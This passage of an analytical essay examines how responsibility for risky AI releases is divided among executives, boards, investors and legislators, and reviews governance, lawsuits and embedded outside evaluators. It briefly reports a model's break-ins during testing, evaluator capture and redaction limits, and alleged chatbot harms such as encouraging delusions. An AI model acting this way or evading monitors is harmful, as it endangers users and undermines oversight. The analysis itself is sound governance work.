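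When leaders argue that someone worse would build AI, they most readily name China. Amodei still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Grace asks what has been tried, and whether China's leader is really beyond reason or incentives. Fear of China is a serious objection to an indefinite American halt, but a much weaker one to a pause shorter than the American lead. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei accepts that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down.

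One forum post, *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*, calls the leaders' insistence that coordination could never happen "an awfully convenient belief". The belief is convenient because it lets them keep building without giving up their warnings, but it may also have been partly true while each leader had to deal with the others alone, without a lawful way to make a deal or a reliable way to check it. As governments and auditors provide both, leaders will find it harder to use the belief as an excuse.

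## Dividing responsibility between person, company and system

A leader whose excuse fails may still not deserve all the blame. When a company releases a risky model too early, some observers use an individual framing, which explains the release by the character and choices of particular people, such as a reckless chief executive. Others use a systemic framing, which explains it by incentives, markets and institutions that would affect anyone in the job, including investors, rivals and weak laws. The framing people choose affects what they try to fix.

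### Two explanations of the same conduct

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of OpenAI, focuses on the individual. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth* (2026), he asks whether readers would want Altman to decide "unilaterally" whether to release a model that could enable a massive bioweapon or cyberattack. The question matters even if Altman is as honest as most executives. Very few people make these decisions, and outsiders often have only their word for what the tests found. An executive who misdescribes a test can defeat a good safety procedure, so an executive's honesty matters more here than it would if anyone could inspect the product.

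Marcus exaggerates Altman's freedom. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can block a release, though it depends heavily on what the company's staff tell it. Marcus's diagnosis focuses on Altman, but he wants outside review of Altman's decisions, which could also bind a successor.

*The Hollow Crown of ChatGPT's Head Honcho*, published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, responds to the *New Yorker* profile of Altman. It argues that his rise or fall isn't the important story, since the industry will demand scale and speed "no matter who wears the industry crown".

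Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* describes how such demands can arise without anyone wanting them. When people compete hard for one thing, anyone who sacrifices another value to get more of it gains an advantage, and the others must copy him or drop out. Eventually everyone is in roughly the same relative position as before, but the value they sacrificed is gone. Alexander imagines a country where every citizen must give himself electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates this, but none can safely stop, and replacing any one of them would change nothing.

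Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and suggests that the trap weakens if they are only 95% selfish. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a change of that size would do little. With five teams, no knowledge of capability, and both µ and enmity (e) set to 1, cutting every team's enmity by 5% lowers the risk of disaster from 80% to about 79%. Enmity is not quite the same as selfishness, but a little goodwill clearly doesn't make every kind of race much safer.

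A better objection is that leaders can face the same demands and respond differently. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, while OpenAI signed an agreement. The citizens in Alexander's country also have equal power, whereas Musk and Zuckerberg can outvote their shareholders. The systemic framing explains well why pressure would persist after a change of leader, but not how much of it a particular leader would resist.

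Focusing on individual leaders has the opposite weakness. The four companies that weakened their promises to pause had such different leaders that one man's character is unlikely to explain why they all did so.

### Finding responsible people in a large organisation

Even within one company, many people contribute to a decision, which makes it hard to tell who is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that blaming whoever is at the top for everything, or blaming the organisation as a whole, distorts responsibility. He preferred to ask what each person caused, and whether that person acted freely and knowingly.

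*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) shows how these tests deal with common excuses. If an executive could be cleared because a replacement would have done the same thing, the replacement could be cleared the same way, and so could the next one, until nobody was responsible. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary when no other sufficient action was present. Suppose a criminal uses one company's model in an attack but could have used a rival's. The first company's release still counts as a cause, because without the rival's model the criminal would have needed it.

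An executive may also say that he didn't know. Thompson still holds him responsible if he should have known such mistakes were probable, as when staff have strong reasons to finish a job quickly, even if he didn't foresee the exact mistake. Thompson compares an official who says "I had no choice" to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain has a choice, though both options are bad. An assessor should therefore list the options a leader really had.

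Responsibility is also easier to assign when the outcome is described narrowly. Investigators of the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico could ask which managers let engineers use riskier pipes than the company's own standards allowed, even though there may be no one person who caused the spill. Similarly, it is usually possible to identify who shortened a particular test, even if the question of who started the AI race has no clear answer.

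Thompson accepts that even the sum of everyone's faults can seem too small to account for a disaster. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think philosophers are too quick to conclude that no individual is responsible. In later work, Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, where nobody is responsible for an outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. Responsibility for a bad AI release will usually be fragmented. For example, one person may have designed a weak test, another set the launch date, and a third decided what to tell the board.

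### Responsibility for the conditions themselves

Thompson's tests work best when someone has departed from an accepted standard, but sometimes the accepted standard is the problem. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) develops a theory for such cases, using the example of clothing factories where people work in dangerous conditions for very low pay. Factory owners say they can't afford better conditions because competitors would undercut them. Some are right, since small subcontractors often operate close to insolvency.

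Under what Young calls the liability model, an assessor blames people who voluntarily and knowingly caused a harm. She still applies this model to managers who break the law or intimidate workers. She adds a social connection model, under which everyone who contributes to an unjust structure, including retailers and shoppers, shares responsibility for changing it. This responsibility is mainly about the future and doesn't imply guilt. A multinational company that buys from a factory still shares this responsibility even if the factory's manager is found guilty.

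A frontier developer resembles the multinational more than the subcontractor because it is large enough to influence laws, industry standards and what its rivals expect. Young draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argued that those who can do more about other people's vulnerability have greater obligations. So a chief executive who can't fairly be blamed for the existence of competition may still have a strong duty to make it less dangerous.

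Young's critics worry that her model lets guilty people off too lightly. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that it plays down the American people's culpability for continuing the Iraq war by re-electing George W. Bush. *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) explains that Young meant a political responsibility, distinct from moral or legal responsibility, which shoppers can have without doing anything wrong. The danger of excusing the guilty is greater with executives. A leader who ignores a warning from his testers has done something wrong, and he shouldn't escape blame by accepting a general duty to improve the industry.

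### Justifications, excuses and mitigating circumstances

Leaders who cite competition to defend their conduct may be making very different claims. They may offer it as a justification, meaning that the act was right in the circumstances, or as an excuse, meaning that the act was wrong but they were not to blame. They may also offer it as a mitigating circumstance, meaning that they were to blame, but less so because of the competition.

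Suppose a leader releases a model early. If he says the release stopped a more careless rival from dominating the market, he is offering a justification, and he should be willing to do it again. An assessor would need evidence that the release made the public safer overall. If he says his staff hid the test results, he is offering an excuse, which fails if he had discouraged them from bringing bad news. If he says a lender was about to cut off the company's funding, he is probably offering mitigation, and it matters whether he had agreed to the lender's terms.

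"We were in a race" could mean any of these, so an interviewer should ask the leader whether he thinks the decision was right. If he does, he can't also offer an excuse, because he would then be admitting that the decision was wrong.

### How framing affects blame and policy

The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein concluded that their own field had relied too heavily on the individual framing. In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022), where "i" stands for individual and "s" for system, they argued that attempts to solve social problems by changing individual behaviour had produced "disappointingly modest" results and had drawn attention and support away from changes to the system.

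Loewenstein had already found experimental evidence for the second claim with David Hagmann and Emily Ho. In six experiments published in 2019, people supported a carbon tax less when they could also choose a nudge that enrolled households in green energy by default. Telling people how little the nudge would achieve removed this effect, which suggests that individual measures do the most damage when people overestimate their effect.

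Critics replied that governments can use both kinds of measure, and that individual measures may help while larger reforms are stalled. Chater and Loewenstein stressed in their response that corporations opposing systemic change have long promoted the individual framing. *An s-frame agenda for behavioral public policy research* (Connolly, Loewenstein and Chater, 2024) later set out how researchers could study systemic policies.

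Their argument doesn't transfer directly to AI executives. The individuals in their work are mostly ordinary people with little power over the system, such as household energy customers. Altman and Amodei have a great deal of power over the system they work in, and blaming it is often more convenient for them. The evidence does suggest that campaigns to remove a chief executive might reduce support for regulation if people thought his departure would solve the problem. Nobody seems to have tested this.

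There is also little direct evidence on whether structural explanations reduce blame for executives. *Shifting the Blame* (2012), by the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher, reports a related experiment in which one player could divide money fairly, divide it unfairly, or let a second player decide. When the first player delegated and the second chose the unfair division, those who lost out mainly punished the second player. People may therefore be too lenient towards a chief executive who lets a subordinate approve a risky release. But executives may deflect less blame by pointing to a market than by pointing to a person, since the traders whom Ziegler and colleagues studied disapproved of trading even where others could replace them.

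### What 272 experts thought

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked experts directly about competition and responsibility. They used the Delphi method, in which people give ratings anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them.

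One of the 24 risks the experts rated was "competitive dynamics", the study's term for races between AI developers or states. On average, they estimated a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risk, the estimate fell to about 7%.

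If the experts are right, more than half the danger from competition can be avoided at reasonable cost, so it is hard for leaders to treat the race as beyond their control. One expert wrote that there were "very easy things industry can do to cool race dynamics", and suggested that developers set up a jointly owned insurer to police its members. Another expected companies to release models even when they privately thought serious harm was probable, as car and chemical companies had done.

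These estimates deserve caution. Respondents rated only the risks they said they knew about, and just 68 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics. Specialists who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried, and the respondents had no record of accurate forecasting. Saeri and colleagues described the pragmatic efforts only briefly, so respondents may have imagined different policies.

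For almost every risk, the experts gave developers of general-purpose AI a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 out of 5, and gave governments, regulators and standards bodies similar ratings. Members of the public affected by AI usually got 2 or 3, although they were among the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues warn of an "accountability sink", in which many parties share responsibility and none accepts it. Competition could make this worse by giving developers a reason to press governments for weaker rules, so both of the groups with the most responsibility could fail to meet it.

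The study can't show how to divide responsibility between a company and its leader, because it treated each developer as a single actor. Its single rating of responsibility also combined whether an actor ought to deal with a risk, whether it could, and how far it caused the harm. But one expert drew a useful distinction, arguing that companies bear far more responsibility when they lobby against regulation and undermine it.

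### The race as a story that leaders promote

If competition reduces a leader's blame, leaders benefit from persuading people that it is fierce. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) examined the dangers of both talking about a race and being in one, including the danger that developers will cut corners. Ó hÉigeartaigh later worked with several journalists and researchers on a history of such talk. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on that work, describes how technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. In an essay opposing AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance".

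But promoting an idea doesn't make it false. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the language of a race reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small number of researchers and China announcing its aim to lead the world in AI. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) takes the rivalry between the United States and China seriously, and debates whether it or the uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous. Even oiip's *The Great AI Game*, subtitled "The Race That Isn't One", describes states and companies trying to keep their advantage and deny it to competitors.

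The rivalry is real, but calling it a "race" also implies that there is a finishing line and that coming second may be worthless. That might be true if the first company to build an extremely powerful AI could stop everyone else from building one. A leader who cites the race to justify a decision should say what the finishing line is and what his company would lose by reaching it a month later.

An AI company leader should say what he has done to make the race better or worse. His past speeches and lobbying records can show whether he was responding to a rival or provoking one.

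### A rule for dividing responsibility

These arguments suggest judging each person by what they knew or should have found out, what they controlled, and whether they used their influence to change or preserve the dangerous incentives. The first two criteria come from Thompson's tests, and the third comes from Young's concern with background conditions. Under the third, a leader cannot cite pressure they helped create as an excuse.

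A leader's efforts to influence the wider system should not cancel his responsibility for his own conduct or his company's. A chief executive who campaigns for a good safety law is less responsible for the law's absence, but he is just as responsible for ignoring a warning about his own company's model.

In the earlier example, a chief executive refuses to give his testers four more weeks, and a criminal then uses the model to attack a hospital. In a more detailed version, the testers had told him in writing that users could get round the safeguards against hacking. The board had tied his bonus to a launch that quarter, and no board member asked about testing before the launch. An investor had promised the company $5 billion if it met the same deadline. A legislature had heard evidence that developers were cutting tests short, but shelved a bill requiring tests after the chief executive and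 the investor lobbied against it.

| | Knew or should have known | Controlled | Used influence to | Is responsible for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | That this model's safeguards were weak | The release date | Block the testing bill | Ignoring the warning and helping to keep the law weak |
| Board | That the bonus rewarded haste | The bonus and, if it intervened, the release | Reward speed | Creating pressure and failing to ask about tests |
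| Investor | That deadlines encourage companies to rush | Its own funding terms | Block the testing bill | Making a rushed release more likely |
| Legislature | That developers were cutting tests short | The rules for every developer | Leave the rules as they were | Letting companies skip tests |

The criminal is responsible for the attack, but that doesn't reduce anyone else's responsibility, so the rule doesn't produce percentages that add up to 100. The chief executive could have prevented the early release by waiting, and the legislature by passing the bill, so each is fully responsible for its own failure.

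On these facts, the chief executive is most responsible for the release, because only he had both the specific warning and direct control of the date. His funding deadline reduces his responsibility, but only slightly if he never asked the investor to extend it. If he had passed the warning to the board and the directors had ordered him to go ahead, much of the responsibility would move to them, though he would still have to explain why he didn't refuse or resign.

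The investor didn't know about the warning, so it would be unfair to blame it for choosing to release an unsafe model. But an experienced investor should know that a $5 billion deadline puts pressure on a testing schedule. The legislature also has a problem of many hands. A committee chair who shelved the bill is more responsible than a member who tried to save it, and an assessor should name them separately if the record allows.

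### Judging the decision by its result

The attack on the hospital makes the release look worse than it would have looked otherwise. Psychologists call this outcome bias. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles that included everything relevant the decision-maker had known. The students rated the thinking behind a decision more highly when the outcome was good. Most of the students who were asked said the outcome shouldn't count, but it affected their ratings anyway.

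An outcome can be legitimate evidence of how careful a leader was when an assessor doesn't know how the decision was made. Suppose half of all leaders are careful and run a 1% risk of a serious attack with each release, while the other half are careless and run a 5% risk. After an attack, the chance that the leader was careless rises from 50% to 83%. After a release with no attack, it falls only to 49%. These figures are invented, but they show why a company's clean record after one or two launches is very weak evidence that its leader is careful.

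Once the assessor has the testers' memo, they learn little more from the attack about what the leader knew. He ignored the same warning whether or not an attack followed. The assessor can check their judgement of the decision by writing it down using only documents from before the release, then asking whether it would change if the hospital had not been harmed. Courts may still make a company pay for the damage, but that is a separate matter from how badly its leader behaved.

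Outcome bias also affects which decisions people examine. Investigators rarely look into a reckless release that ended well, so the leader keeps his reputation and may take the same risk again. An outside evaluator could correct for this by reviewing a random sample of uneventful releases.

### Changing the leader, or blaming nobody

After a disaster, the simplest individual remedy is to replace the person in charge. In the hospital case, a new chief executive would inherit the bonus, the investor's terms and the weak law. He might be braver than his predecessor, but the company would be relying on his courage. A public apology can be even less useful. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, observes that a leader who ceremonially "takes responsibility" often suffers few consequences, while the search for others responsible stops early.

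Blaming the system can be just as unproductive. The 9/11 Commission wrote that its aim had "not been to assign individual blame". One of its leaders later explained that a list of culprits would have split the group. The commission instead blamed a "failure of imagination", and wrote that information "was not shared" without saying who should have shared it. Thompson argues that this weakened the proposed reforms, because nobody can redesign a job without knowing what the person in it decided and could have done instead. The commission did recommend a national intelligence director to coordinate the agencies, but Congress never gave the post the authority it needed over budgets and staff.

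Thompson proposes making particular people responsible for the design of the system. They would look for faults, recommend changes and be held accountable if they failed to act. They would need enough independence to criticise the organisation and enough knowledge to understand it. People with both are hard to find, because those who know most about an industry have often worked in it.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and an agency that gave honest but unwelcome ratings risked losing its customers. The US Senate approved a plan for an independent board to assign the agencies instead, but Congress dropped it from the final law. If frontier developers can freely choose and dismiss their new safety auditors, they will have the same power over those auditors that banks had over rating agencies. Replacing a chief executive wouldn't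 fix that, and the officials who set the rules for choosing and dismissing auditors should be held accountable for it.

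## Who can hold a leader to account

Most checks on frontier developers act on the company, not on the person who runs it. The company pays a fine or a court stops its product, while the leader keeps his job, shares and votes. Holding him personally to account means removing him, taking his own money, barring him from the industry or, in the worst cases, imprisoning him. Very few people can do any of these things to the five leaders, and their attempts so far have mostly failed.

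### Boards and Anthropic's trust

A board can dismiss a chief executive without proving that he broke a law. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman this way in 2023, but he returned within days after the staff revolted. Directors who want a dismissal to last need reasons they are willing to publish and a successor who wants the job. At SpaceX and Meta, the founders' votes protect them from dismissal. At Google, Pichai could replace Kavukcuoglu much more easily, but he is also responsible for the company's profits, so he might not do it for the sake of safety.

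Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to keep some directors independent of the people who profit from the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which special shares let the trustees elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three. They can now fill four of seven seats. According to loops, before the share sale they had chosen Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. The fourth seat was empty.

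The trustees can't dismiss Amodei themselves, so they would have to choose directors willing to do it. The fourth seat matters most because it gives those directors a majority. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, describes a check on the trust's control of one designated seat among the four. If the trustees nominate someone for that seat, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. In a fight over Amodei's job, the staff might therefore decide whether the trust has a majority. That is a large concession after what happened at OpenAI, though Anthropic's staff might judge their leader more harshly than OpenAI's did.

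Stockholders may also be able to change the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the share sale, pointed out that a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent. Loops found no such power in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. The agreement would show whether the founders' 50.1% of the general vote counts towards that majority.

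The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' extra votes were meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders. Those votes protect Amodei both from investors who want him to move faster and from investors who think he is reckless. The trustees have filled board seats but have not publicly removed a director, so nobody knows how they would act in a serious conflict.

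### Investors, employees and whistleblowers

Investors who cannot outvote a founder can still sue, and securities law applies to individuals more directly than most AI law does. Directors and executives who sign a misleading prospectus can owe investors damages even if they didn't intend to mislead, unless they can show that they checked it with reasonable care. In November, Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Fear of liability may have encouraged the disclosure, but METR's critical review, published five days earlier, could also explain it.

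Regulators can use securities law against a leader. In 2018 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued Elon Musk for tweeting that he had secured the funding to take Tesla private. It asked a court to bar him from running any public company. He settled by paying $20 million and giving up Tesla's chairmanship for at least three years, but stayed on as chief executive.

Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to monitor a risk critical to the business. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people, a Delaware judge let such a suit proceed in 2021, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement, so the directors lost little of their own money, but Boeing agreed to add a director with safety experience. Shareholders bringing a similar suit against an AI company's board would have to show that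 the company itself was harmed, which could be difficult if the victims were all outsiders.

Employees can resign, but a single resignation does little harm to a large company and removes a critic from its internal debates. Resigning works mainly by informing other people, and it works better when it exposes a practice that the company can't defend. When Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, he helped reveal that the company had threatened departing staff with the loss of their shares if they criticised it. Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the terms. Jacob Coxon accused Anthropic of recklessness when he left in September 2026, but Amodei remained in charge. The accusation concerned the company's whole strategy, which Amodei openly defends, so he had nothing comparable to retract.

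A whistleblower can stay in the job and report a danger instead. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has protected some of them since January 2026. The law forbids developers from retaliating against an employee who reports a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and pass the reports to their officers and directors at least once a quarter. A leader who receives such a report can't easily claim ignorance of the problem later. But the law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. Others, such as a salesperson who saw an alarming test result, would have to rely on other laws.

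### What the courts have and haven't decided

Musk's suit against OpenAI was the most direct attempt to remove one of the five leaders through the courts. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he sought $150 billion in damages.

On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains that the jury was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission, so Altman can't cite the verdict as proof that he kept his promises. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.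 The judge thought there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, and Goldman reports that she suggested an appeal might be difficult because whether Musk had missed the deadline was a question of fact.

State governments have sued OpenAI over harm to users. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed suit on October 14, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. According to their complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

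Even a successful case of this kind may not make the person in charge personally liable. In 2024, in lawsuits over harm to young users of social media, Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed claims that Zuckerberg was personally liable for concealing the dangers of Meta's platforms. She ruled that his control of the company was not enough without specific evidence that he took part in the concealment. The litigation against Meta continued. A plaintiff who wants to hold an AI executive personally liable will therefore probably need the executive's messages or orders, as well as proof that the company did wrong.

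In November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, November 2026). They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite the leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity. Under that law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice, which is hard to show for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. If the suit succeeded, it would stop the companies' work without punishing any executive, and it might discourage executives from voicing their fears publicly.

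### Attorneys general, SB 53 and the White House accord

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more influence over OpenAI than Musk did, because the company wanted their approval before it restructured in 2025. They used that influence to secure the safety committee's power to stop a release and the directors' duty to put the mission first in decisions about safety. That duty binds Altman personally, because he is a director. But to show that he had broken it, an attorney general would have to find out how he had reasoned in a private meeting.

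California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which the developer pays rather than its chief executive. That is a small penalty for a company like Anthropic, which takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate of revenue. The law does more by creating a record that boards, investors and journalists can use.

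The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they have the standards that the auditors should presumably check them against.

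Missing the deadline would not necessarily be illegal, even though the company would have broken its promise. The government could still respond informally, as the Pentagon did when it blacklisted Anthropic, but it can use that power against cautious companies as easily as careless ones. Falsely claiming to have met the deadline would be riskier, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat the claim as deception.

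The leaders themselves have proposed stronger regulators. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares Amodei's plan to the Federal Aviation Administration, Hassabis's to FINRA, and Altman's to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Amodei's regulator would have the power to block a release from the first day. As Axios describes them, all three plans would control models, companies or countries. FINRA also registers individual brokers and can expel them from the industry, so an AI regulator that copied this feature could act against an executive without shutting down his company.

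### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators can find out what a leader's staff told him, but they can't dismiss or fine anyone. Altman followed Amodei in committing to embedded evaluation in September 2026, promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun receiving access of this kind. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories, and it decides what material falls into those categories.

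OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the four arrangements. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes more of Apollo's terms.

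| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or period | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and records, and approved employees | A handful of models, with selected tests and transcripts |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them within agreed categories | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for any non-public information |
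| Other limits | None announced on internal models | Nothing learned from talking to staff, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently | No published results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant each request for more access and must approve the people Transluce sends. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House accord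 but not Altman's pledge. Altman has not fulfilled the pledge on these terms, but he still could, and Transluce intends to return in early 2027 with broader access.

The ban on publishing results about internal models leaves a serious gap, because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company can use it, as the break-ins during testing showed. Transluce will give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, and can also take disputes over access there. That committee can block a release, so it may be a more useful reader than the public. Reporting to the committee also means that OpenAI's directors couldn't later claim not to have known what Transluce found.

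### Whether monitors without state backing are captured

Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, thinks these arrangements will fail. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) starts from Amodei's comparison of Anthropic's evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines, whereas the evaluators are there because Anthropic invited them.

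Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If an evaluator with the same skills earns a fifth of what the people at the next desk earn, Karpf expects the evaluator to apply for a job there eventually. If the companies' backers pay evaluators enough to match staff salaries, the evaluators depend on the people they are meant to check. He thinks the evaluators would probably end up more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books, than like a bank supervisor.

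Gyges (2026) adds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with ties that close might have to withdraw from an audit. Goodfire's position is also awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion before choosing it as an assessor, and thinks its work resembles a contractor's.

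The comparison with Arthur Andersen is weaker than it looks. Enron paid the firm $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. METR relies on donations, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, though it did accept free use of the company's models. Andersen also had a legal mandate, since securities law required Enron to have an auditor, but this didn't help because Enron could choose the auditor and pay it well to be agreeable. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect auditors, restricting the other work they could sell to clients, and making them wait before taking certain senior jobs with those clients.

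Official supervisors can also become too deferential, even though state backing protects their access to banks. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why it had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. He found that its staff were reluctant to challenge the banks they supervised and were afraid to speak up.

METR's conduct so far also counts against Karpf's prediction. It published its doubts about Anthropic's August risk report while depending on the company for access. But capture usually takes years, and METR's team had been inside for less than three months. METR's independence also didn't stop Anthropic from controlling what evidence it could publish. In an exercise with four developers early in 2026, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) found that, with stated exceptions, redactions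 had removed nothing important to its conclusions. In the autumn, when METR had much deeper access to one company, redactions removed most of its best evidence. METR could tell readers this because its agreement let it disclose redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

Karpf is right that a company can deny a voluntary monitor access, but that doesn't mean voluntary monitors always end up serving the company. A law could guarantee access, let a public body assign evaluators, and fund them through a levy on all developers. OpenAI's protocols already include cooling-off periods, which, if long enough, address Karpf's worry about job offers. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. That proposal should show whether Anthropic is willing to give up its power to choose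 its evaluators and redact their work.

### Rules that reach individuals in other industries

Banking and food law have gone further than AI law in holding senior people personally responsible. The United Kingdom introduced its Senior Managers Regime for banks in 2016, after a parliamentary commission found that top bankers had claimed ignorance or blamed collective decisions. Regulators must approve each senior manager, whose responsibilities are set out in writing. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine the manager or ban them from the job, but only if they show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament dropped an early plan to make managers prove their innocence.

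The bank TSB's failed computer migration closely resembles a rushed AI release. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new system that wasn't ready, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023, five years after the failure, they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to get enough assurance that the main supplier was ready. They did not fine TSB's chief executive. In 2018 they fined the chief executive of Barclays, Jes Staley, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower, but he kept his job.

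The evidence that the regime works comes mostly from the people under it. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. Firms have a reason to tell their regulator this, and the survey had no comparison group. The small number of fines could mean managers have become more careful, or that cases are hard to prove. The regime also creates a lot of paperwork, and in 2025 the British government proposed halving the burden.

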